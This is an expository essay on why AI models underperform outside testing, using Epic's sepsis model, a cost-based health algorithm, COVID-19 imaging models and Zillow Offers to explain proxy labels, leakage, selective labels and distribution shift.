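Sepsis is a severe reaction to infection that damages the organs, and patients do better if treatment starts early. In 2018 Epic Systems, a large American supplier of hospital record software, released a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes and alerts staff when the score passes a threshold. Epic reported an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.76 to 0.83. The AUC is the chance that a model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient with the condition than to one without it, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

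Hundreds of hospitals were using the model when Andrew Wong, Karandeep Singh and colleagues published an outside test in 2021. The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* summarises their study, which covered 38,455 hospital stays by 27,697 adults in Michigan between December 2018 and October 2019. The hospital was already running the model, so the researchers could compare its scores with what later happened to each patient. They ignored alerts that came after a clinician had intervened.

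Patients developed sepsis in 2,552 of the stays, or 7 per cent. The model's AUC was 0.63. It raised an alert in 6,971 stays, nearly one in five, and still missed 1,709 of the sepsis cases, or 67 per cent. Only 12 per cent of the patients it flagged had sepsis, so staff would have had to examine about eight patients to find one case. The model identified only 183 patients with sepsis whom clinicians had not promptly given antibiotics, or one for every 38 stays with an alert.

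Epic disputed the study, as Jercich reported in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. Singh himself said Epic's analysis wasn't wrong and that the two sides had defined sepsis and its onset differently.

Tests at other hospitals also produced results below Epic's range. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support Tools* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) pooled three studies of the model covering 11 sites, including the Michigan one, and reported an AUC of 0.65. In one of those studies, the AUC ranged from 0.54 to 0.72 across nine hospitals.

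Epic released a revised version of its sepsis model in 2022. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 hospital visits in four American health systems, each of which had tuned it to its own past patients. Its AUC was 0.82 to 0.92, in line with the 0.83 to 0.86 Epic had reported. The original version had an AUC of 0.65 to 0.84 on the same patients and did worse at every site.

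False alarms remained common. When the researchers set the alert threshold to catch 60 per cent of cases, 13 to 26 per cent of flagged patients had sepsis. That threshold was a score of 14 in one health system and 37 in another, so a hospital that copied another's setting could have received far more or far fewer alerts than it expected. In August 2025 more than 100 organisations were still using the original version.

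The model only alerts clinicians. A system that used the same scores to order antibiotics by itself could do more harm. The case is useful mainly because researchers have explained in some detail why the original figures were too high.

### Proxy labels

A proxy label is a recorded quantity that developers use in training as a substitute for what they want to predict. Hospital records have no field that reliably shows whether a patient had sepsis, so Epic used billing codes. Singh told the University of Michigan that people bill differently across services and hospitals. Epic also defined the onset of sepsis as the moment a clinician acted, for example by ordering antibiotics. The model therefore learned to predict which cases clinicians would recognise and when, and a test against the same labels scored those predictions as correct. The test mostly didn't penalise the model for missing cases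 that clinicians had also missed, where an alert would have been most useful.

Other definitions of sepsis also have problems, and the choice of definition greatly affects a model's measured performance. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, ran the revised model on 198,494 visits to the Mass General Brigham hospitals. With the same model and patients, the AUC was 0.85 under the definition that American public health officials use for surveillance, 0.89 under the one most common in research, and 0.94 under one based on the rules for hospital quality reporting.

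A better-known proxy is the cost of a patient's care. Many American health systems offer extra help to patients with complex needs and choose candidates with an algorithm that predicts future health-care costs. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, studied one such algorithm that affected millions of people. Patients with scores in the 97th percentile or above qualified automatically. At that percentile, Black patients had on average 26 per cent more chronic illnesses than white patients. Black patients made up 17.7 per cent of those who qualified automatically, and the researchers calculated that without the bias the share would have been 46.5 per cent.

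Black patients tend to receive less treatment for the same illnesses, so their care costs less. If two patients' care costs $5,000 a year each and one has trouble getting appointments, that patient is probably sicker.

An ordinary test would not have revealed this. As Chicago Booth's *How Some Experiments Use Emails to Control for Systemic Bias* explains, the algorithm was well calibrated on cost, and Black and white patients with the same score went on to cost about the same. Even a developer who checked calibration separately for each group would have found nothing wrong. The bias appeared only when the researchers compared the scores with a measure of illness. The manufacturer confirmed it on national data for more than 3.5 million patients, and a new label that combined cost with the number of chronic conditions reduced the bias by more than 80 per cent. (The number of recorded conditions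 is a proxy too. Someone who rarely sees a doctor will have fewer diagnoses on file, so a label of this kind may still understate that person's needs.)

### Leakage

Leakage occurs when a model has information in training and testing that it won't have when somebody needs the prediction. Ramadan, Liu and colleagues (2025) give an example in *Diagnostic Codes in AI Prediction Models and Label Leakage of Same-Admission Clinical Outcomes*. They used the diagnosis codes of 180,640 patients to predict who would die in hospital. The predictions were highly accurate, but two of the most important codes were for brain death and palliative care. Hospitals finalise diagnosis codes only after the patient has left or died, yet 40.2 per cent of the published models that predict outcomes within a single hospital stay used such codes as inputs. According to *Challenges and Recommendations for Electronic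 Health Records Data Extraction and Preparation*, the codes also don't usually show when a doctor made the diagnosis, so a developer can't easily separate early diagnoses from late ones.

The leak in the original sepsis model was harder to spot. Its inputs included antibiotics, which doctors give to patients they already suspect of having an infection. The University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection may be cribbing doctors' suspicions* (2024) describes a study of 77,000 adults that tested for this. The model's AUC was 0.87 when the researchers counted every score during a patient's stay, 0.62 when they counted only scores from before the patient met the criteria for sepsis, and 0.53 when they counted only scores from before anyone ordered a blood culture. So most of the model's apparent skill came from clinicians' own suspicions, recorded as tests and treatments.

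The revised model does much better on this check. Wong and colleagues found that its AUC in the four health systems they studied was still 0.80 to 0.90 when they counted only scores from before the first sign that clinicians suspected sepsis. Dutta and colleagues found a larger drop, to 0.75, when they counted only predictions from before the first order for a lactate test, which doctors often use to check for sepsis.

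The way researchers score a model can also rely on knowledge of the future. A patient who stays in hospital for a week gets hundreds of sepsis scores, and researchers usually reduce them to one. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, did this for 31,951 stays in the Tufts Medicine hospitals. For patients who developed sepsis, they took the highest score in the eight hours before it began, and for everyone else the highest score of the whole stay. The revised model's AUC was 0.86. But hospital staff don't know in advance which eight hours to look at, and this method ignores false alarms earlier in the stay of a patient who later develops sepsis. When the researchers instead judged each prediction by what happened in the next eight hours, the AUC was 0.62 and there were 24 false alerts for every true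 one. A similar change of method lowered the AUC less at Mass General Brigham, from 0.89 to 0.84, but Mass General Brigham had tuned the model to its own patients and Tufts had not.

Some models described as predicting a disease only detect it once it is present. *From chronic kidney disease classification to genuine early prediction* (Suleiman, Garba and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 169 studies of AI for chronic kidney disease and found that 122 dealt with disease the patient already had. Doctors identify the disease largely from the level of creatinine in the blood. A model given the creatinine result from the same visit can score very well by reproducing the doctors' rule, but it gives no early warning.

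Leakage also occurs when the same person appears in both the training data and the test data. The model may then recognise the person rather than the condition. Leakage affects fields well beyond medicine. Kapoor and Narayanan (2022), in *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, collected reports of failed results from many fields and found leakage in every one. *On the Evaluation Protocol of Gesture Recognition for UAV-based Rescue Operation* (2026), a paper about using drones to read hand signals, gives their count as at least 294 affected papers in 17 disciplines. Kapoor and Narayanan looked for fields where somebody had already reported trouble, so their figures show that leakage is widespread but do not measure the share of all papers affected.

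### Selective labels

Labels are selective when an organisation's own earlier decisions determine which people's outcomes it learns. For example, a lender finds out whether applicants repay only if it approves them. Suppose its staff turn down nearly everyone with an irregular income, and approve only the few who give a reassuring explanation in person that nobody writes down. The records will then show that people with irregular incomes repay very well. A model that approves all of them will pass any test on those records but lose money once the lender starts using it.

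In hospital records, an undiagnosed patient often looks the same as a healthy one. Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients have a disease. Doctors test the 200 who look most likely to have it and find 60 cases, and the other 40 sick patients go home untested. A model that flags exactly those 60 patients will get a perfect score on the records, though it misses 40 per cent of the real cases. A better model that flags all 100 will appear to have raised 40 false alarms, so a developer relying on these records would pick the worse model.

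The tests of the revised sepsis model don't show whether it would find cases that clinicians never catch. The research definition counts an infection only if clinicians ordered a culture and gave antibiotics, so, as Wong and colleagues acknowledge, their study leaves out sepsis that nobody treated. The tests measure only how well the model anticipates cases that clinicians eventually catch.

They also point out that an alert can raise its own measured accuracy. If it prompts a doctor to order a culture and antibiotics, the patient becomes more likely to meet the definition of sepsis, and the alert then counts as correct. The recorded rate of sepsis didn't change when the hospitals introduced the new version, which is some reassurance. But those hospitals had already been using alerts from the old version, so the effect could already have been present. A silent trial avoids the problem because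 clinicians never see the alerts.

### Unrepresentative samples

In the first year of the COVID-19 pandemic, researchers rushed to build models that could recognise the disease in chest X-rays and CT scans. Roberts, Driggs and colleagues reviewed this work in *Common pitfalls and recommendations for using machine learning to detect and prognosticate for COVID-19* (2020). They found 2,212 papers from January to early October 2020, removed the irrelevant and poorly documented ones, and examined the remaining 61 in detail. They judged that none of the models was fit for clinical use, although some of the X-ray models had reported accuracies as high as 99 per cent.

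Many of the faults were in the choice of patients. Sixteen of the 61 papers took their comparison group from a collection of pneumonia X-rays of children aged one to five, while the COVID-19 patients were adults. A model could score very well by distinguishing children from adults. Testing it on a random fifth of the images wouldn't reveal this, because age would separate the two groups in the test images too. The review cites an experiment in which other researchers blanked out the lungs, and a model could still identify which collection an image came from, with an AUC above 0.92.

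Only 13 of the 61 papers reported testing a model on images from a different source, and in one of those 13 the test collection included the images used in training. The overlap arose because people had merged public collections and released them again under new names. Even a test on a properly separate collection may not show that a model is reliable. *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* found that models built in this way owed most of their performance to shortcuts, which are features that go along with the disease in the images but aren't signs of it, and that the same shortcuts could work in outside data as well. For instance, if two hospitals both X-ray their sickest patients in bed and the rest standing up, a model that has learned to recognise the position will do well at both.

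A sample can also contain too many easy cases. In the study by Dutta and colleagues, about two-thirds of the visits ended with the emergency department sending the patient home, and hardly any of those patients had sepsis. The AUC was 0.89 overall but only 0.75 for patients admitted to hospital from the emergency department. The lower figure is more relevant to a hospital that wants to use the model to monitor patients on its wards.

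### Missing records

Missing records can improve a test score because researchers have to leave some patients out. The revised sepsis model is unreliable in the first hour of a visit if there is no blood count yet, and Epic recommends disregarding its scores during that time. Wong and colleagues therefore excluded patients who met the criteria for sepsis within that hour and had no blood count. These were 9.8 per cent of all sepsis cases in one health system and 30.1 per cent at the University of Michigan. At Michigan, the model caught 60 per cent of the remaining 70 per cent of cases, or about 42 per cent of all patients with sepsis. The study reports the exclusions, but a manager who saw only the 60 per cent figure would overestimate what the model could do.

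Gaps also affect the patients who stay in the sample, because someone has to decide what a blank means. At Mass General Brigham, a blank in the oxygen supply field counted as breathing ordinary air. That is usually right, but if a nurse puts a very sick patient on oxygen and doesn't record it, the model will treat the patient as healthier than they are.

### How medical AI performs at other sites

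The gap between the developer's figures and outside tests varies a lot among Epic's other models. Patel and colleagues reviewed 22 studies covering more than 2.3 million patients and could pool results for five models.

| What the model predicts | AUC reported by Epic | AUC in outside tests |
|---|---|---|
| Sudden deterioration in hospital | 0.80 | 0.79 |
| Sepsis (original version) | 0.76–0.83 | 0.65 |
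| Unplanned readmission | 0.73 | 0.70 |
| Need for end-of-life care | 0.89 | 0.76 |
| Missed appointments | 0.77 | 0.62 |

The deterioration model, which predicts death or an unplanned move to intensive care, did about as well elsewhere as Epic had reported, perhaps partly because hospitals record deaths and transfers promptly and fairly accurately. That can't be the whole explanation, because missed appointments are just as easy to record and the model that predicts them did badly. Only two studies tested the missed-appointment model, one of them on people with HIV, so the patients in those studies may have differed from those Epic used.

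Recent reviews of other medical AI also find that models do worse at new sites. *Assessing the generalizability of artificial intelligence in radiology* compared how six models performed where they were built and elsewhere. All six did somewhat worse elsewhere, and the largest drop was often in the share of healthy people the model correctly cleared, which matters most when the condition is rare. Six models is a small sample, but *Advances in the Interpretation of the Electrocardiogram by Artificial Intelligence* also describes substantial and uneven losses in performance when models that read heart tracings are used at a different hospital.

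Such tests are still uncommon. *AI for Health Care Quality and Patient Safety*, a review of health-care AI, found external or multicentre validation in only 15 (5.5 per cent) of its core records. In the kidney review, 21 of the 169 studies tested a model on patients from another place or an independent group. Suleiman and colleagues rated none of the 169 as having a low risk of bias overall.

*Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* argues that models should be expected to perform worse in a new setting, where patients and equipment differ. It also lists tools that researchers have evaluated across independent populations, including those for diabetic eye disease, lung nodules and acute kidney injury. This seems a fair correction to the more pessimistic reviews, because a hospital can test a model on its own patients, and the model may still be worth using after a moderate drop in performance.

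Testing a model on data from elsewhere is much better for detecting an unrepresentative sample than for detecting a bad label. If every hospital in the country uses cost to measure patients' need, a model that predicts cost will pass the test at all of them.

### Would more data or a larger model solve the problem?

Developers often reply that these are the problems of small datasets and simple models. They are partly right, and a short formula shows which part. Suppose someone estimates a quantity, such as how common a disease is, from n independent records. The expected squared error of the estimate is

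b² + σ² / n

where σ² measures how much individual records vary and b is the bias, meaning the amount by which the records are wrong on average. Collecting more records shrinks the second term towards zero and leaves the first as it was.

In the earlier example, 10 per cent of patients had a disease but the records showed 6 per cent. With 1,000 records, the usual 95 per cent margin of error around that 6 per cent is about 1.5 percentage points either way. With a million records it is about 0.05 points, so the hospital would be much more confident in an estimate that is still 4 points too low.

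More data helps with errors that come from chance. Roberts and colleagues found that 19 of the 32 COVID-19 diagnosis models whose images they could count were developed with fewer than 2,000, and larger collections would have made their results steadier. More data also helps with unrepresentative samples, but only if it comes from the kinds of patients who were missing before. Epic stores more than 325 million patient records, but Patel and colleagues note that it trains its models on data from a small number of hospitals. Adding ten more hospitals of different kinds would probably help more than adding ten more years of records from the same ones. When records are incomplete by chance, a larger dataset helps because it will contain enough complete ones. If the gaps are mostly in the records of the sickest patients, a larger dataset will have the same gaps.

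More data or a larger model doesn't fix proxy labels. The manufacturer of the cost algorithm had data on 3.5 million patients, and the same bias appeared in that data. A larger model would have predicted cost more accurately without predicting need any better. Selective labels don't improve either, because a lender that adds a million more approved loans to its data still doesn't learn whether the applicants it turned down would have repaid. Leakage may get worse, since a more powerful model is better at finding information in the data that reveals the answer.

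The revised sepsis model is the best evidence for the developers' reply. It is clearly better than the original, it uses a more flexible method, and hospitals can train it on their own patients. But Wong and colleagues say that Epic also addressed earlier criticisms of the model's design, including its use of antibiotics as an input and its choice of labels. Nobody has separated the effects of these changes, so the improvement can't be credited to the more flexible method alone.

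A large general-purpose model may avoid some of these problems. A hospital can ask it how ill a patient is without first training it on cost records or billing codes, so it won't necessarily pick up their errors. But the hospital still has to test the model, and if it uses the old records to do so, it will count the model's correct answers as mistakes wherever the records are wrong.

The hospital needs to know the true condition of a modest number of patients. In the example with 1,000 patients, doctors sent 800 home untested, and 40 of those had the disease. If the hospital tested 200 of the 800 at random, it would expect to find about ten with the disease and would learn that its records were missing a large share of the sick.

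## What happens when conditions change after training?

A hospital that tests its model on this year's patients learns how often it makes errors on them. The error rates may no longer hold next year if the hospital takes over a clinic in a retirement town, a new virus arrives, or doctors start treating the disease earlier. Distribution shift is a difference between the cases developers used to build and test a system and the cases it handles in use. An unrepresentative sample causes a shift from the first day, but other shifts come later, so even a careful test before launch can't rule them out.

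### Three ways conditions can change

Let X stand for the information a system has about a case, such as a patient's age and test results, and Y for the outcome it predicts, such as whether the patient has the disease. The joint distribution P(X, Y) gives how often each combination of the two occurs. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) writes it in two equivalent ways:

P(X, Y) = P(Y | X) × P(X) = P(X | Y) × P(Y)

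P(X) is how common each kind of case is, and P(Y | X) is how likely the outcome is for that kind of case. P(Y) is the outcome's base rate, and P(X | Y) describes what cases with and without the outcome tend to look like.

In covariate shift, the distribution of inputs, P(X), changes but P(Y | X) does not. The hospital with the new clinic has many more patients over 80, but a given set of test results at a given age still means what it did before. A model that had learned P(Y | X) perfectly would still give the right probabilities. Real models learn it well only for the kinds of inputs they saw often in training, so mistakes about 85-year-olds that hardly affected the test score become common.

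In base-rate shift, also called label shift or prior probability shift, P(Y) changes but P(X | Y) does not. People with flu have similar symptoms in January and July, but far more people have flu in January, so a fever is more likely to be caused by flu in that month.

In concept shift, the relation P(Y | X) itself changes. *Managing dataset shift by adversarial validation for credit scoring* (2021) gives the example of a sudden change in the economy or loan policy. An airline employee with a good salary and a clean credit history was probably a safe borrower in January 2020 and a much riskier one by April, even if the details on the application form were the same.

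Base-rate shift is the easiest change to calculate. The welfare agency's fraud detector catches 90 per cent of fraudulent claims and clears 95 per cent of honest ones. Suppose the share of fraudulent claims falls from 20 per cent to 2 per cent.

| Per 10,000 claims | 20 per cent fraudulent | 2 per cent fraudulent |
|---|---|---|
| Frauds caught | 1,800 | 180 |
| Honest claims flagged | 400 | 490 |
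| Precision | 82 per cent | 27 per cent |

The model has not changed, but the share of the agency's flags that are correct has fallen from four in five to just over one in four.

An agency that knows the new base rate can correct the scores with Bayes' theorem, as *Shift Happens* (2021) explains. If π₀ is the old base rate and π₁ the new one, the correction is

new odds = old odds × [π₁ / (1 − π₁)] ÷ [π₀ / (1 − π₀)].

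Here that means multiplying the odds by about 0.08. A claim scored at 90 per cent (odds of 9 to 1) under the old calibration now has only a 42 per cent chance of being fraudulent. To have a 90 per cent chance, it would need an old score of about 99 per cent. The correction works only if P(X | Y) has stayed the same. Concept shift has no general correction, because the relation between X and Y has changed in a way nobody knows yet.

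### Shifts that deployment causes

The fall in fraud might be the detector's own doing. If it deters people from cheating, fraud becomes rarer and the detector's precision drops. Researchers use the term performative prediction for cases where a prediction influences the outcome it is about, and *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) describes it as a distribution shift in response to deployment. A model with settings θ then has to perform well on the distribution D(θ) that it brings about, so its expected loss is

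PR(θ) = E over z ~ D(θ) of ℓ(z; θ)

where z is a case and ℓ is the loss from the model's prediction on it. Ordinary testing replaces D(θ) with a fixed set of past cases.

The problem is older than machine learning. According to *Performative Prediction* (2023), the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that any economic forecast published with enough authority would change what people did and so invalidate itself. Later scholars replied that a forecast can in principle account for its own effect if outcomes vary continuously with forecasts.

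A traffic forecast can change the delay it predicts. Suppose a road would have a 30-minute delay if nobody forecast one, and each minute of forecast delay sends enough drivers elsewhere to shorten the real delay by half a minute. A forecast of 30 minutes then produces a delay of 15, while a forecast of 20 turns out to be correct. If the forecaster repeats the last delay each day, the forecasts go 30, 15, 22.5, 18.75 and settle near 20. If drivers reacted three times as strongly, a forecast of 12 minutes would be correct, but the daily updates would swing further and further away from it.

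*When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) notes that people in medicine often predict an outcome in order to prevent it. Suppose a model flags 100 patients, 60 of whom would get worse without treatment, and prompt treatment prevents this in 40 of them. Only 20 of the 100 then get worse, so the model looks much less accurate than it was. If a developer retrains it on these patients' records without accounting for the treatment, the new model will learn that such patients are at fairly low risk and may stop flagging them.

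Some of the best measurements of a feedback loop come from house prices. The American property website Zillow publishes an automated estimate of a home's value, called the Zestimate. Fu, Jin and Liu (2023), in *Does Human-algorithm Feedback Loop Lead To Error Propagation?*, studied homes in Austin, Boston and Pittsburgh. They used Zillow's 2019 algorithm updates, which abruptly changed the estimates even though the homes themselves had not changed. A Zestimate 1 per cent higher before listing raised the seller's asking price by 0.733 per cent on average. With the asking price held fixed, a Zestimate 1 per cent higher after listing raised the sale price by a further 0.081 per cent. Zillow then used asking and sale prices to update its estimates.

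In the researchers' simulations, errors died out because each step in the feedback loop passed on only part of the error. Price disturbances from March 2020 also faded within a few months. So a feedback loop doesn't necessarily make a model unreliable, and researchers can measure its strength.

Opponents who want the system to fail are a harder problem than drivers avoiding a forecast traffic jam, who don't care whether the forecast is right. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* treats adversarial attacks as a related case, since the attacker changes an input as little as possible to get a different result. Thieves look for cases that a fraud detector gets wrong and then produce more of them, and enemies in war do the same with a weapon's sensors.

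Suppose a bank's fraud detector misses 10 per cent of fraud, and all the missed cases are small payments at petrol stations. If half of the other thieves discover this and switch to such payments, the detector will catch 45 per cent of fraud instead of 90. The original test was accurate for the old mix of frauds, but thieves can change that mix. The bank therefore needs to know the worst gap in its system and how easily someone could find it, as well as the average error rate.

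### Zillow Offers

In April 2018 Zillow began buying homes through a business called Zillow Offers. It made cash offers to owners who requested them, then made light repairs to the homes it bought and put them back on the market. Rich Barton, who returned as chief executive in February 2019, set a target of 5,000 homes a month within about five years.

*Jaeger v. Zillow Group, Inc* (2022), a US district court order in a lawsuit by Zillow's investors, summarises their account of how Zillow priced homes. A pricing expert adjusted the Zestimate, which estimated the home's current value. Other models then predicted how long the home would take to sell and how its value would change in the meantime. On the November earnings call (Zillow Group, 2021), Barton told investors that the business depended on forecasting prices accurately three to six months ahead. Zillow had tested its ability to do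 this with historical data and simulations. It aimed to keep its profit or loss per home within 2 percentage points of breaking even.

That left little room for error. Zillow Group's *Form 10-K* for 2021, its annual report to regulators, gives the Zestimate's median error as 2.65 per cent for homes listed for sale and 7.26 per cent for other homes. Zillow Offers sold its homes for an average of $387,600 that year. At that price, a typical error was about $10,000 on a listed home and $28,000 on an unlisted one, while 2 per cent of the price was less than $8,000. The error is lower for listed homes at least partly because Zillow already has the owner's asking price. People who asked Zillow to buy their home had often not listed it, so the higher figure is probably the better guide to the starting estimate. The experts and the other models may have reduced the error before Zillow made a final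 offer.

An error in forecasting the whole market affects every home a company buys, so buying thousands of homes doesn't average it out. Michigan Public (2021) reported that Zillow bought 9,680 homes in the third quarter of 2021. At $387,600 each, a market forecast that was 5 per cent too high would cost Zillow about $190 million.

In 2021 Zillow relied more on automation while the housing market was unusual. Sales had frozen early in the pandemic, and prices then rose at a rate that Barton called unprecedented. In February Zillow began using the Zestimate as its initial offer in some areas, which, according to the complaint, removed the pricing expert from that step. In June it changed the Zestimate to react faster to market trends.

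Zillow's first large forecasting error was profitable, because home prices rose more than the company had expected. Largely as a result, it made 5.76 per cent per home in the second quarter, nearly three times the upper limit of its target range. At a conference in September, Jeremy Wacksman, the chief operating officer, acknowledged that rising prices had helped, but said that some of the improvement would last. For the fourth quarter, Zillow expected to lose 5 to 7 per cent per home.

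On 18 October Zillow stopped signing contracts for new purchases, citing a backlog of renovations. On 2 November Zillow Group (2021) announced that it would close the business and cut about a quarter of its workforce. Fortune (2022) put the job losses at 2,000. Zillow wrote down the value of its homes by $304 million for the third quarter and expected another $240 million to $265 million of losses in the fourth. The annual report gave a lower total of $407.9 million. The segment that contained Zillow Offers lost $881 million before tax that year, including $71.2 million in impairment and restructuring costs.

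Zillow's own explanation was that it could not predict prices. Barton said the errors went in both directions and were much larger than the company's models allowed for. This is a clear case of concept shift, because the way a home's features and recent prices related to its price a few months later had changed. Barton did not use the pandemic as an excuse, saying it would be "naive" to assume that nothing similar would happen again. If this explanation is right, the expansion was premature, because tests on historical data couldn't show how the models would perform in a market unlike any in that data.

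Economists had warned of a different problem before Zillow closed the business. In *Flip Flop* (Kiger, 2021), the Stanford finance professor Amit Seru describes it as adverse selection, in which the people most willing to accept an offer are those for whom it is too generous. Suppose two homes look identical in the data and the model values both at $400,000, but one is worth $420,000 and the other, next to a noisy bar, is worth $380,000. The average error is zero. The first owner refuses a $400,000 offer and the second accepts, so Zillow loses $20,000 on the only home it buys. Deployment causes this shift too, because a test on all homes is a poor measure of the model's error on the homes whose owners accept.

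Seru had studied the business with three colleagues, using data from 2013 to 2018. One of them, Tomasz Piskorski, writes for Columbia Business School that a valuation error of just over 5 per cent can be enough to attract problem homes. Only about 10 per cent of the serious sellers who asked Zillow for an offer sold to it, so the homes it bought could easily have been worse than the rest. But sellers always know more than the buyer about their own homes, so adverse selection alone doesn't explain why a large profit in spring turned into a large loss by autumn.

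The investors blame managers. They allege Zillow was missing its purchase targets and responded with Project Ketchup, a programme that added "overlays" to the prices set by the algorithm and the analysts. The 2022 order describes average increases of 4 to 8 per cent between about June and August 2021. The same court's *Jaeger v Zillow Order Granting Class Certification Motion* (2024) describes increases of up to 7 per cent, after which purchases more than doubled in one quarter. Zillow allegedly also cut contractors' pay to save money, after which many turned down work and unsold homes piled up. Seru likewise says Zillow began to bid more for standard homes than its own model predicted they were worth.

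If these figures are right, the overlays alone were large enough to turn break-even purchases into losses of the size Zillow expected. The figures are still allegations. On 5 October 2026, the Supreme Court declined to hear Zillow's appeal, according to *Zillow Group, Inc. v. Jaeger* (2026), a notice from WLF, a legal group that had backed the company. Law360's *Jaeger v. Zillow Group Inc et al* gives a trial date of September 2027.

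The three explanations fit together fairly well. According to the complaint, Zillow had concluded that it was underestimating how fast prices were rising. A model that lags behind a rising market makes low offers, which produce large profits on the homes it buys but too few purchases. Both give managers a reason to raise offers, and if the market then slows, they will have overpaid for thousands of homes. Higher offers would have attracted some owners of better homes, but would also have increased the loss on every bad one. Zillow's rivals struggled as well (Redfin closed its own home-buying programme in 2022, and Opendoor has persistently lost money), so the overlays are unlikely to explain all of Zillow's loss. The trial may clarify how much each cause contributed.

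### Sepsis alerts in the first COVID-19 wave

The pandemic also changed conditions for the original Epic sepsis model. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) counted the model's alerts in four health systems from November 2019 to April 2020. The study used the same alert threshold everywhere, counted at most one alert per patient per day, and lined up the records by the week of each system's first COVID-19 case.

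Three weeks before the first case, the hospitals had 10,159 patients on an average day and the model flagged 953 of them, or 9 per cent. Three weeks after, they had 6,634 patients and the model flagged 1,363, or 21 per cent. Patient numbers had fallen by 35 per cent, while alerts had risen by 43 per cent. Two weeks later there were 1,504 alerts a day.

Part of the change occurred because hospitals had cancelled planned operations, so many of the healthier patients were gone. If only patients without alerts had left, the same 953 alerts a day would have amounted to 14 per cent of the smaller patient total. The other 410 daily alerts must have come from patients who were sicker or whose illness resembled sepsis in the data.

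Wong and colleagues did not measure accuracy, so their study doesn't show that the model got worse. Many of the additional alerts may have been for patients in real danger. Even so, Wong and colleagues point out that hospitals had built their response to alerts around bacterial sepsis, and that response may not suit patients with COVID-19. Correct alerts can also burden a short-staffed ward. The University of Michigan paused the alerts in April 2020, three to four weeks after its first COVID-19 patient arrived, because nurses reported that there were too many.

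### Detecting drift

The nurses noticed the change because alerts are visible immediately. Drift, a shift that develops while a system is in use, is easiest to detect in the system's inputs and outputs. An organisation can compare this month's inputs with the training data, or track the share of cases that the system flags. In adversarial validation, the organisation trains a second model to tell old cases from new ones. If that model does no better than guessing, the inputs probably haven't changed much in any way it could detect.

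These checks are quick, but they produce false alarms. An organisation that tests 200 inputs every day, each with a 1 per cent chance of a false alarm, should expect about two a day. The checks can also miss concept shift entirely. If a factory is about to close, its workers' loan applications will look the same as last year's, even though the workers are now less likely to repay.

Even a real change in the inputs can have more than one explanation. Suppose that 20 per cent of a clinic's patients have flu, that 90 per cent of those with flu have a cough, and that 15 per cent of the others do. Overall, 30 per cent have a cough, but one week the figure rises to 50 per cent. If this is a base-rate shift, about 47 per cent of patients now have flu. If it is a covariate shift, in which more people with coughs are coming in but a cough is as likely to indicate flu as before, about 31 per cent have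 flu. *Invariance assumptions for class distribution estimation* (2023) shows that, under its assumptions, data alone cannot distinguish the two, so the clinic has to test some patients for flu.

Outcomes settle the matter, but they can take months to arrive. Suppose a lender makes 1,000 loans a month and learns after a year whether each borrower has defaulted. A recession raises the default rate from 2 to 3 per cent. The first month's loans will eventually show about 30 defaults instead of 20, which would happen by chance about once in 50 months, so a cautious lender might wait for a second month's results. The number of loans it makes before it has the evidence is

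n + r × D

where n is the number of outcomes it needs, r is the number of loans a month and D is the delay in months. With n = 2,000, r = 1,000 and D = 12, that is 14,000 loans and about 140 additional defaults. A lender that triples its business collects the 2,000 outcomes sooner but still has to wait a year for each one, so it makes 38,000 loans before it has the evidence. Rapid growth therefore makes late detection much more expensive.

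Zillow was in this position in the third quarter of 2021. It sold 3,032 homes and bought about three times as many, so it learned the real price of about one home for every three it bought. Most of the losses it expected in the fourth quarter were on homes it had already agreed to buy.

Some organisations can use earlier signals, such as missed first payments for a lender, or bids on listings for a company that buys and resells homes. A shift may affect these proxies differently from the final outcome. Waiting longer doesn't help when the system's own decisions prevent an outcome from being recorded, as when a lender refuses an applicant.

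### Are large pretrained models more robust?

Developers now often build AI for a task by adapting a foundation model, a large model trained on a broad collection of data. Such a model might perform better in new conditions because it has learned from more varied examples. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) finds that covariate, label and concept shift can all still cause unacceptable errors in these models. Recent tests have produced conflicting results on how much pretraining helps, partly because they measure different things.

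Medical imaging has some of the most favourable results. *nnFoundation* (2026) compared pretrained models for three-dimensional scans with models trained from scratch, on familiar data and on data that differed in clinically realistic ways. The pretrained models did clearly better on the unfamiliar data, and one of them had the best results of any model tested.

Results for satellite images are less encouraging. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) describes the EarthShift benchmark, which tested eight foundation models on new places, sensors and periods. Pretraining on satellite data gave no more robustness than pretraining on ordinary photographs or training directly on the task, and performance fell by roughly 15 to 20 per cent in each case. *Beyond Accuracy* also reports its own tests on images corrupted in various ways, in which the models pretrained on satellite data were the more overconfident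 group in all 15 comparisons. The models also differed in other respects, so the choice of pretraining data may not be the cause.

*Empirical Evaluation of Out-Of-Distribution Performance of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) tested models under shifts in three datasets of tabular records, the kind of data that banks and public agencies use. Performance fell most when models predicted lead exposure in children from a different socioeconomic group, and least when they predicted voting in a different region. Models pretrained on real data tended to score higher under shift than those pretrained on artificial data, but their scores did not fall by less. Their average drop was only about 0.019 in AUC, though some drops were much larger.

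If one model's AUC falls from 0.90 to 0.85 when conditions change and another's falls from 0.80 to 0.78, the first is still the better choice, even though its original score overstated its later performance by more. The evidence suggests that pretraining often produces a better model for unfamiliar cases, but doesn't reliably make the test score a better guide to performance in use.

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) warns that a model can look robust because the benchmark resembles its pretraining data, and still fail when the goals or the way people use it change. When the training data is very large, developers may struggle to find test cases that are new to the model. Broad pretraining helps with covariate shift because the model is more likely to have learned from patients or places like the ones it is later used on. It helps much less when the relation between inputs and outcomes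 changes after training ends. A model trained on every house sale up to the spring of 2021, for example, would still have had no sales from that autumn.

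## What went wrong when governments automated benefit and fraud decisions?

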